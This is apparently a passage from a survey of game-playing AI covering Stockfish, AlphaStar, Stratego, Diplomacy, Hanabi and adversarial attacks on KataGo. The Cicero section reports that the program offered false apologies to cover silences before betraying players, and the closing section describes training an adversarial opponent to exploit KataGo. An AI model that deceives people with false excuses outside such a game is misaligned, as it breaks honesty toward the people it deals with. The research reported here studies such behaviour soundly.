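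Earlier in the thread, another user had posted test positions to support the change. In one, the new version found within three seconds a move that led to a draw, while the old one still preferred a losing line after 38 seconds. ShashChess's developer did not dispute this evidence about playing strength.

Something useful was lost with the hand-written formula. A player could see that an engine had subtracted 0.6 for an exposed king, and no single number inside NNUE has such a clear meaning. But the formula showed only how the engine scored the position at the end of a line, and its choice of move also depended on comparing millions of lines. The formula's terms were also less reliable as chess lessons than they looked, since Kaufman had found that an intuitive principle could be worth almost nothing. Anyone who wants the old formula can still run an earlier version, and ShashChess's developer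 planned to keep it as an option.

### Championships since the change

Hand-written evaluation at first remained competitive with networks trained by self-play. Leela won two TCEC seasons in 2019 and 2020, but Stockfish won others with its old evaluation. In the 100-game final of Season 18, which ended in July 2020, Stockfish beat Leela by 23 wins to 16, with 61 draws. In the next final, using NNUE, it won by 18 to nine. Over 100 games each, the scores of 53.5 and 54.5 are too close to show that NNUE made Stockfish stronger, and Leela was improving too. Fishtest's comparison of the two evaluations measures the difference better.

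Stockfish has won every season since. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in Season 28 (2025). Reckless, a newcomer that also combines alpha-beta search with NNUE, took Leela's usual place in the Season 29 final, which Stockfish won 59–41 in 2026. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, this was its twelfth title in a row. Stockfish 19, released that September, gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor.

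People still do much of the work behind these results by writing and refining the search and designing the network. Stockfish 18 improved the search by correcting evaluations according to patterns found during the search itself. Its threat inputs came from a large community effort. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) explained that these inputs show the network directly which pieces attack or defend each other. People chose to include these relations and training determined how much each one counted, the same division of work as in Bonanza.

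Volunteers also donate the computer time for testing Stockfish. Human games still play a small part in that testing. Since version 16.1, the developers have tested changes from starting positions drawn from games on the public chess site Lichess. Stockfish isn't trained to imitate those games, but they influence which positions a patch must play well to be accepted.

The grandmaster's role shrank much more than the programmer's. Benjamin had told engineers what Deep Blue misunderstood, and Kaufman had chosen evaluation values for Rybka and Komodo. For Dragon, Kaufman supervised the training of a network on Komodo's evaluations, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Dragon by Komodo Chess*. He and his colleague Mark Lefler later retired from running Komodo. In 2025 Dragon dropped out of the TCEC's top division for the first time, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division,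 the Superfinal starts on Sunday*. In the release notes for Stockfish 18 and 19, the Stockfish team thanks programmers and volunteers but doesn't mention any grandmaster's advice on evaluation.

### The "bitter lesson" and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used chess and Go as leading examples in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into programs. This satisfies the researchers and helps at first, but in the long run progress levels off, and general methods that can use ever more computing power overtake this approach. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale this way.

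Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. One of his examples was convolution in image-recognition networks, the same built-in feature that Marcus had pointed to in AlphaGo Zero. Brooks also objected that the systems needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and he doubted that hardware would get cheaper fast enough to keep this approach affordable as it grew.

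Stockfish's record supports Sutton's argument when it comes to evaluating positions. People spent decades improving the evaluation by hand, and a small neural network beat it by about 90 Elo points when it was introduced. Even before that, Kaufman and Fishtest had made progress by using results from huge numbers of games to overrule expert opinion. Deep Blue, however, supports Sutton's argument less well than his essay suggests. It relied on massive search, but it evaluated the positions it reached using 8,000 features that people had chosen and mostly weighted by hand.

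The record supports Brooks's view of how to build an engine. NNUE is fast because its designers exploited the fact that a chess move changes only a few squares, and Stockfish's search has many rules that would make no sense outside games like chess. In 2026 Stockfish's developers were still making it stronger by adding inputs for threats and pairs of pawns. Sutton could answer that a larger network with more computing power would learn these relations without being given them. That may be true, but an engine in a championship has limited time to move, and a network that receives the relations as inputs doesn't use any of that time to work them out.

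Leela is closer than Stockfish to the kind of system Sutton recommended, with a general learning method and fewer parts designed for chess. Stockfish beat Leela in ten TCEC finals between 2020 and 2025, but in most of them Stockfish's evaluation had been trained on Leela's games.

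## Case reports: games where human data was needed to find good play

Leela could learn chess from random play, but in some other games random play almost never completes a winning plan. DeepMind ran into this problem with the video game StarCraft II and used human replays to get past it. Developers working on other games later managed without them, usually by making practice much cheaper or the task easier at first. (Programs for Diplomacy and Hanabi need human data for a separate reason, which is to understand the people they play with.)

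### What AlphaStar took from human replays

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Two players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and scout. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races with different units, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. At each step, DeepMind's program AlphaStar had to choose an action, the units to carry it out, a target, and when to act next, which gave it about 10²⁶ options.

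*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) explains why random exploration fails here. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might work better, but the program would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and fly them well. If it does any of this badly, it loses more often than before, so training steers it back to ground troops. It would have to complete the whole sequence by chance, over thousands of steps, to learn that aircraft are worth having.

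AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. Its networks learned from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the game's official online system.

Human play still influenced AlphaStar in two ways during the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, which discouraged it from abandoning a whole branch of human strategy. The main agents also received goals taken from human games. For each goal, the training system picked a random replay and recorded the first 20 buildings and units the player had made. It sometimes gave the agent extra reward for following a similar build order. By the time AlphaStar played on Battle.net, it was free to choose its own strategy.

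DeepMind tested what each use of human data contributed:

| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as goals | 1,540 |

A bot that never does anything scores zero on this scale. StarCraft's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418, so the version without human data played very badly. More surprisingly, starting from human play and then training only to win (third row) added just 84 points to imitation, while the penalty added another 380. In StarCraft, human games helped most when they kept influencing the program throughout training, whereas AlphaGo Master had needed them at most as a starting point.

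These tests were much smaller than the full project, using one map and one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and stopping after 10¹⁰ steps. AlphaStar's training system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so that is a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for the final agents. Vinyals and colleagues had also chosen the network's design by how well it imitated people, which may have put the version without human data at a disadvantage. The tests show that self-play failed with this design and this amount of training, but they leave open what a much longer run would have found.

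### The league

StarCraft also has many of the cycles that can trap plain self-play. In another of DeepMind's tests, an agent that trained only against current versions of itself reached 1,519 Elo, while one that also trained against past versions reached 1,540. But the first agent forgot how to beat older versions of itself. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

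DeepMind responded by training its agents against a league of opponents. In half of its games, a main agent played a past member of the league, chosen with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. Suppose p is 2 and the league has three past members, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the hardest in about 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%.

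Other agents in the league searched for weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' test rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters also relied on human data, because training kept resetting them to the imitation network. Main exploiters were reset each time they added a copy of themselves to the league, and league exploiters had a 25% chance of the same reset.

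The full league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 TPUs, and produced almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on Battle.net with all three races, which put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top league. It was not superhuman in the way AlphaGo Zero was.

A later project suggests that a program might need far fewer replays. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) describe in *SCC* an agent called StarCraft Commander, which followed AlphaStar's main ideas with about a tenth of the computation. They trained imitation networks on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three peaked at slightly above 70% wins against the game's elite built-in bot. The quality of the games mattered more than the number, as training on 17,173 replays from stronger players raised the peak to about 85%. The full set of 105,034 did help once they doubled the number of examples in each training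 step.

A win rate against one bot is weak evidence of how many different strategies a network has learned, and AlphaStar used human replays largely to get that variety. But after league training, StarCraft Commander beat two top professionals 2–0 each. Wang and colleagues also state that human strategies are extremely difficult to find from scratch, though AlphaStar's test remains the main evidence for that. For StarCraft, human data was necessary at the budgets these projects tried, and a few thousand good games may have supplied much of what was needed.

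### OpenAI Five used rewards instead of examples

Like StarCraft, the five-a-side battle game Dota 2 has long games and hidden information. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of agents, learned it without human demonstrations by playing against current and past versions of itself. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the agents beat a professional team and 99.4% of the online players they faced.

OpenAI used reward shaping in place of recorded games. Its engineers wrote a dense set of rewards for achievements such as collecting gold or killing an enemy hero. An agent that plays at random will occasionally collect gold, so training can begin long before the team wins a game.

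OpenAI also made Dota 2 easier by simplifying some of the rules, allowing only a subset of the heroes, and writing fixed code for certain decisions. Its result therefore shows that professional-level play in a large video game was possible without human demonstrations, but not that the same approach would work for the full game of StarCraft.

### Generals.io, with and without human games

The online strategy game Generals.io is a better comparison because the same lead developer, Matej Straka, built agents for it both with and without human data. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Armies grow over time and spread across the grid, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Players see only their own cells, adjacent cells, and a scoreboard showing each side's total land and army.

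Straka's first agent, which started from human replays, got stuck at about the top 100 on the public ranking. It attacked constantly, which worked against many people but not against those who could defend and build up an advantage. More exploration might have broken this habit, but the simulator was too slow for that.

Reward shaping got the agent improving again. The developers gave each position a potential φ, which was higher when the agent had more land, army and castles than its opponent. After every move, the agent received the change in φ as an extra reward. Suppose φ starts at 0, rises to 0.5 when the agent takes some land, falls to 0.2 when it loses part of it, and counts as 0 once the game is over. The extra rewards are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to zero. They add up to zero in every game, so they cannot change which strategy is best, but they can change how fast training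 finds it. In practice, training never reached the best strategy, and different weights for land, army and castles produced visibly different styles of play.

The developers also had the agent practise against a pool of three earlier versions. Together these changes took it into the top 25. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written bot. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* puts its win rate against the very best human players at about 10%.

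The developers dropped the replays, the shaping and the pool for the second agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). It started as a random network, played only its current self and received a reward only at the end of the game. The developers had rewritten the simulator to run on a graphics processor, which raised its speed from about 3,500 turns per second to over 40 million.

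Even at that speed, the agent could not learn from the normal starting positions, where the two generals stand at least 17 steps apart. Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder. At first they placed the generals two to six steps apart, where random moves often win. Once the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, they moved the generals further apart. The fifth and last stage used distances of 17 to 28 steps.

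After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the public ranking for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Against the two strongest human players it won 189–67 and 32–18. It was almost certainly better than the first player, but it played the second only 50 times, so that margin could be partly luck. It also beat its predecessor 22–1, losing once because of a failed connection.

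Human replays therefore saved effort in Generals.io but were not necessary. The faster simulator, the curriculum and far more practice replaced them. The two agents also had different networks, so their records don't measure how much the replays were worth. A controlled test, with four runs of each kind, measured the effect of reward shaping more cleanly. The shaped agents were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours but only 90 ahead after 48. Straka and colleagues think the advantage would keep shrinking, and the final agent trained on about ten times as many turns as the test agents.

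The curriculum still relied on a human idea, that the game gets easier when the generals start close together, but noticing this takes no skill at playing the game. StarCraft has no equally obvious shortcut, since a plan to build aircraft takes a long time to carry out wherever the bases are. It also offers far more choices per turn, with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar compared with at most 4,761 for a Generals.io agent (nine for each cell of the largest grid).

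### Stratego and the difference between hidden and hard to find

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Each player has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements, and the game tree is far larger than that of Go. Stratego still did not need human examples, which suggests that size and hidden information alone do not make them necessary.

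DeepMind's agent DeepNash did without. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play alone, with no search. To stop it from going round in cycles, they changed the reward for each move by

−η · log(π / π_reg)

where π is the probability the agent now gives the move, π_reg is the probability under a reference policy, and η sets the strength of the effect. With η at 0.2, an agent that plays a move half the time when the reference plays it a tenth of the time loses about 0.32. The opponent's moves change the agent's reward in the opposite direction. Training continues until the agent settles down, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again. In small games, Perolat and colleagues can prove that this process leads to an equilibrium.

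AlphaStar had a similar penalty, but its reference was human play and stayed fixed, while DeepNash's began as a random policy and improved with the agent. Both penalties discourage sudden changes of strategy, but only AlphaStar's introduces strategies the agent has not discovered itself.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and reached third place. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, helped by spending about a year looking for weaknesses in successive versions, and the developers added steps to filter out obvious mistakes during play.

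*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that reached a vastly superhuman level at Stratego for a few thousand dollars. Earlier efforts had cost millions without getting as far. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A second network estimated the identities of hidden pieces so that the agent could search through plausible positions before moving.

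Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. According to the match archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the agent's strategy was fixed and Niemeijer knew it, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the agent. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the system also beat top human players in other games with different rules.

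Human demonstrations were therefore unnecessary in Stratego, and by 2025 they would have saved little money. This is probably because good play in Stratego can be built up in small steps. Taking a weaker piece helps a little even without a larger plan, whereas a half-finished plan to build aircraft only wastes resources.

### Minecraft: video first, then milestones

Minecraft has no opponent, so all the difficulty comes from the long chain of tasks. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground.

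In 2022 OpenAI's Video PreTraining project trained an agent to play Minecraft using videos of people playing. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained a network on these recordings to infer players' actions in ordinary online videos, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of them. The agent first learned to imitate the labelled videos, then improved through reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from a randomly initialized network.

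A year later, an agent called Dreamer collected diamonds without human examples. It learned a model that predicted the results of its actions, and practised inside that model. Dreamer received a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so people still supplied the order of the tasks. Its version of the game was also easier, because blocks broke much faster and the agent could craft an item with one command, whereas OpenAI's agent had to drag items with a mouse.

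So human video was not necessary for finding diamonds, but the two projects don't show whether it was necessary for OpenAI's harder task. Dreamer 4, released in 2025, went back to recordings of human play for a different reason. Its developers wanted it to learn without practising in the actual game, so its experience had to come from other players.

### Mahjong and competitive Pokémon

Prominent agents for two other games learned from human play, but this does not show that either game required it. Microsoft's Suphx learned riichi (Japanese) mahjong from records of strong players on the online site Tenhou, then improved through self-play. In 2020 its developers reported that it rated above 99.99% of Tenhou's ranked players. Random discards rarely complete a winning hand, so human games gave Suphx a much better start. It also had help that did not come from human players, since it could see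 the hidden tiles during part of its training. The developers gradually took this information away.

In competitive Pokémon, two players choose teams and battle without knowing everything about each other's team. The Metamon project reconstructed what each player could see in more than a decade of recorded online battles, trained agents on this data, and later added games between agents. In 2025 its best agents reached the top 10% of active players. A Pokémon battle ends even when the moves are random, so human demonstrations are probably less important here for discovering how to win. They may be more useful for showing which teams people use, because there are so many possible teams that an agent training without human data could spend its practice on teams nobody uses.

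## Tournaments with people: games where self-play learned the wrong conventions

In a two-player zero-sum game like competitive Pokémon, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. But when a game involves partners, a good move may fail because the partner doesn't understand it.

### Two conventions and a safe choice

Suppose two partners in a card game may tap the table to send a signal. A tap could mean "play your newest card" or "play your oldest card", and either works if both partners use the same meaning. They can also ignore taps and play safe. Both partners receive the same score:

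| | Second player reads "newest" | Second player reads "oldest" | Second player ignores taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player means "newest" | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| First player means "oldest" | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| First player ignores taps | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A program that trains with copies of itself can settle on either meaning and score 10. Programs from two separate training runs will settle on different meanings about half the time, so they average 5 when paired, which is worse than ignoring taps. If 90% of people read a tap as "newest", a program that knows this will average 9 with them, but it can't work out which meaning people use through computation alone.

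The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of regularity a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises his definition as a self-sustaining solution to a coordination problem that had other solutions. The meaning of a tap sustains itself because nobody gains by being the only one to change it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a toy card game of the same type, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

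### DORA in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Few players get far without allies, even though only one player can win.

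If the game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all the players' squares. Players with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking.

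*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Facebook program that learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. DORA's policy network proposes up to 50 for each player, and the program computes an approximate equilibrium among them. It also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units to find combinations the network missed.

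The developers first tested this method on a two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of the variant, including the top-ranked one, who could practise against it as much as they liked. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. But programs that the developers trained specifically to beat it won up to 90% of their games.

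In Diplomacy, a seven-player game, the developers seated one copy of a program with six copies of another. DORA's main opponent was SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). SearchBot combined search with a model trained to imitate players in 46,148 online games. It had averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people.

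| One copy of | With six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs did badly against each other, probably because each had learned its own conventions. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, for instance, and a newcomer who makes the opposite choice gets no help. Slightly weaker play could explain DORA's 11.0% in the first row, but not the results between the two runs. They used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds, so they should have been about equally strong and scored close to 14.3%.

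To reach the 36.3% in the fifth row, Bakhtin and colleagues started from human games, used a fixed model of human play to propose moves throughout training, and stopped early, after 50,000 training updates. After 300,000 updates, the score had fallen to 28.4%. When they let self-play change the proposals too, the program scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. In Diplomacy, more self-play made the program worse at playing with human-like partners, whereas self-play had taken AlphaGo Master far beyond its human starting point.

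### Six-player poker

Having more than two players does not by itself cause this problem. Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, learned by self-play with no examples or strategic guidance, according to Facebook AI (2019). Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports that it outplayed more than a dozen elite professionals. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, so a $100 big blind would mean winnings of $4.80 per hand. Pluribus also won in another test, where single professionals played against five copies of it.

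The minimax guarantee doesn't cover six-player poker, so nobody could have known in advance that self-play would be enough. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. A poker player can win without an ally, and so doesn't need to share the other players' conventions.

### Diplodocus and the penalty for leaving human play

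DORA's developers then built Diplodocus, which also learned by self-play but paid a penalty for moving away from human play. On each turn it looks for a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score and τ is the policy of a network trained to imitate people. D is the distance between the two policies, the sum over all moves of π · log(π / τ), and it is zero when they match. AlphaStar used a similar penalty, mainly so that it would keep exploring human strategies.

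The best policy under this formula gives each move a probability proportional to τ · exp(Q / λ), where Q is the move's expected score. Suppose people play move X 90% of the time and move Y 10%, but Y scores five percentage points more. The program plays Y about 15% of the time with λ at 0.1, and 94% of the time with λ at 0.01. If the two moves score the same, it plays each as often as people do, whatever λ is. The penalty therefore matters most when several conventions work equally well, and a clearly better move can still overcome it.

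People don't all play alike, so Diplodocus assumes the other players' λ values range from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it uses 0.0001 for its own moves. It therefore expects fairly human play from the others but is almost free to choose the best reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The tournament also included DORA, retrained with the same network design, and BRBot, which had learned the best replies to the imitation network. The table gives ranks among the 43 players with at least five games, and one standard error for each score:

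| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The differences among the top four are too small to rank them, and the developers did not claim to have shown that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The contractor running the games ended many of the first 80 too early.

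DORA's 13% was close to average for this field. Learning from scratch had produced an ordinary player among people, although the same method had beaten the top specialists in the two-player game.

Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which program had played them. One thought DORA failed to "account for vindictiveness", because it kept expecting a neighbour not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once and turned them against it. The same expert saw avoidable blunders when DORA worked alone, so its conventions were probably not its only problem. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed on which one, with one expert calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak.

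Despite the penalty, Diplodocus sometimes used strategies unfamiliar to human players. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop its successor, describes its play in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its western border weak. Most people playing France could have attacked but didn't, because they didn't see a German navy as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus won Zijlstra's trust by repeatedly supporting his units, then launched a crippling attack on him. Zijlstra now fights harder for safe regions such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, but he still finds the German opening too risky to copy in full.

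### Cicero negotiates in English

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. In earlier negotiation experiments, programs trained by self-play had developed a language that no person could read. Meta, formerly Facebook, therefore trained its program Cicero on human conversations. The records covered 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million in total.

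Cicero chose its moves separately from writing its messages. A network trained on human games predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning step then adjusted those predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, with the same kind of penalty as in Diplodocus, and chose Cicero's orders. Cicero had no lie detector, but the planning step raised the predicted chance that a player would break a promise if doing so would benefit that player enough.

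Next, a language model wrote a message based on the orders planned for Cicero and the recipient. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. In 2022 Cicero entered an online league under an ordinary username. Over 40 games its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Meta didn't tell the players in advance that one of them was a program.

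Cicero also learned human excuses. Zijlstra explained that its messages had to match its plans, so when it intended to betray a player, the filters often rejected every honest message and it went silent. On the next turn it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. He presumed that people in the training games often said this after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

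Cicero's results may have depended less on its language than on its moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy. Cicero still needed English to negotiate at all.

Newer language models don't need records of Diplomacy games to learn English, because they have already learned it from other text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes software that lets any of them play the full game. However, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that they can negotiate rather differently from people.

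### Hanabi and coordination without human data

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players try to build five piles, one of each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The best possible score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players have a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced players therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "you can play this card now".

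Self-play programs have averaged over 24 points with copies of themselves, but they often fail with other partners. Researchers have tried to prevent this without using human games. One method, Other-Play, relies on the colours being interchangeable. In training, it shuffles the colour names separately for each partner, so a private rule such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card" stops working.

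Another method, off-belief learning, controls what a program may conclude from its partner's moves. In the first stage of training, the program interprets those moves as if the partner had followed a fixed, simple policy, so a hint carries only its literal meaning. In each later stage, it assumes the partner followed the policy learned in the previous stage.

*The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that Other-Play programs scored higher with human partners than self-play programs did. But in 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT compared Other-Play with a bot that followed hand-written rules. They found no significant difference in the scores, and people clearly preferred the rule-based bot as a teammate.

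Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built bots to stand in for human players. The bots for two-player Hanabi learned to imitate people from 101,096 games on hanab.live, then improved by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. Plain self-play programs averaged 10.2 points with these bots, while programs trained with off-belief learning averaged 21.0 without any human data. The bots scored 22.8 with each other.

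Dizdarević and colleagues also trained programs to be good partners for a model of human play. These programs scored 19.4 points when the model had learned from a small public set of 1,858 games, and 22.6 when it had learned from the full collection. Off-belief learning scored between the two, about a point and a half below the higher score. This is good evidence that coordinating with human-like partners does not always require human games.

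The result looks less general with a second test partner. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also used Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions human players have written down. The paper compared self-play methods with programs written by language models. Each model had up to two hours to write a Hanabi program and improve it by testing it against copies of itself.

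| Program | Score with itself | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
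| Hybrid of self-play and code by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that programs from separate runs can agree almost perfectly with each other and still play badly with human-like partners. Off-belief learning worked well with the bots trained on human games but failed with Will-Hanabi, so its success with those bots didn't mean it could handle human conventions in general.

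The hybrid in the last row also learned by self-play, but training rewarded it for choosing the same moves as the language model's code. Diplodocus was trained similarly, except that the hybrid's human conventions came from a written guide rather than thousands of recorded games. When people have already explained their conventions, an AI can apparently learn from a description much of what it would otherwise learn from recorded games.

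The code written without the guide also contained some human knowledge. The language models could already recall many of the conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points in a quiz about them. All the partners in these tests were bots, so the tests don't measure how well the hybrid would play with people.

### Maia predicts human chess moves

The Maia chess models need human games because they are built to predict which move a person will play. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft released the first of them in 2020. They trained nine networks, one for each rating level from about 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players at that level on the chess site Lichess. The networks resembled AlphaZero's but chose their moves without search.

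Each Maia network best predicted the moves of players rated near those it had trained on, with a peak accuracy of about 52%. The versions of Stockfish and Leela that the researchers tested did not exceed about 46% at any rating level. In 2024, Maia-2 replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. Self-play could not have taught any of these models which mistakes a player rated 1100 tends to make, because the rules of chess don't contain that information.

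## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

People call a Go program superhuman because of its average results, most of which come from games against other programs or its own earlier versions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo would have an Elo rating of about 4,500 if it searched 512 positions per move. The best human had a rating of 3,845, which implies an expected score of about 2% against it. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest player, won an official match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap and extra time. He was given these advantages because people can no longer compete with the program on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

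A rating predicts how a program will do against typical opponents, whereas the minimax guarantee concerns the worst possible one. The difference between perfect play and a program's result against its worst opponent is its exploitability:

V − min over y of u(x, y)

As before, x and y are the two players' strategies, and u is the average result, here for the program. V is the result of perfect play, which is 0 if the players take each side equally often. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent averages −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1. DORA's developers had trained opponents to look for such weaknesses in two-player Diplomacy, and Wang and colleagues did the same in Go.

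### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

The attacking program started from random weights and played against copies of KataGo that had stopped learning. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights, and during a game it could only make legal moves.

An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will look for good replies, but the attacker's search drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a move loses to one correct reply and wins against everything else, and KataGo's network gives the correct reply a 5% probability. An ordinary search would eventually value the move at −1, but the attacker's search values it at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and plays it.

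The attacker first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't use search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more deeply.

The first successful attacker, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. It took one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the territory around them. A human player might reasonably have passed there, expecting both sides to agree that the stones were dead, but KataGo had trained under the same rules used in these games.

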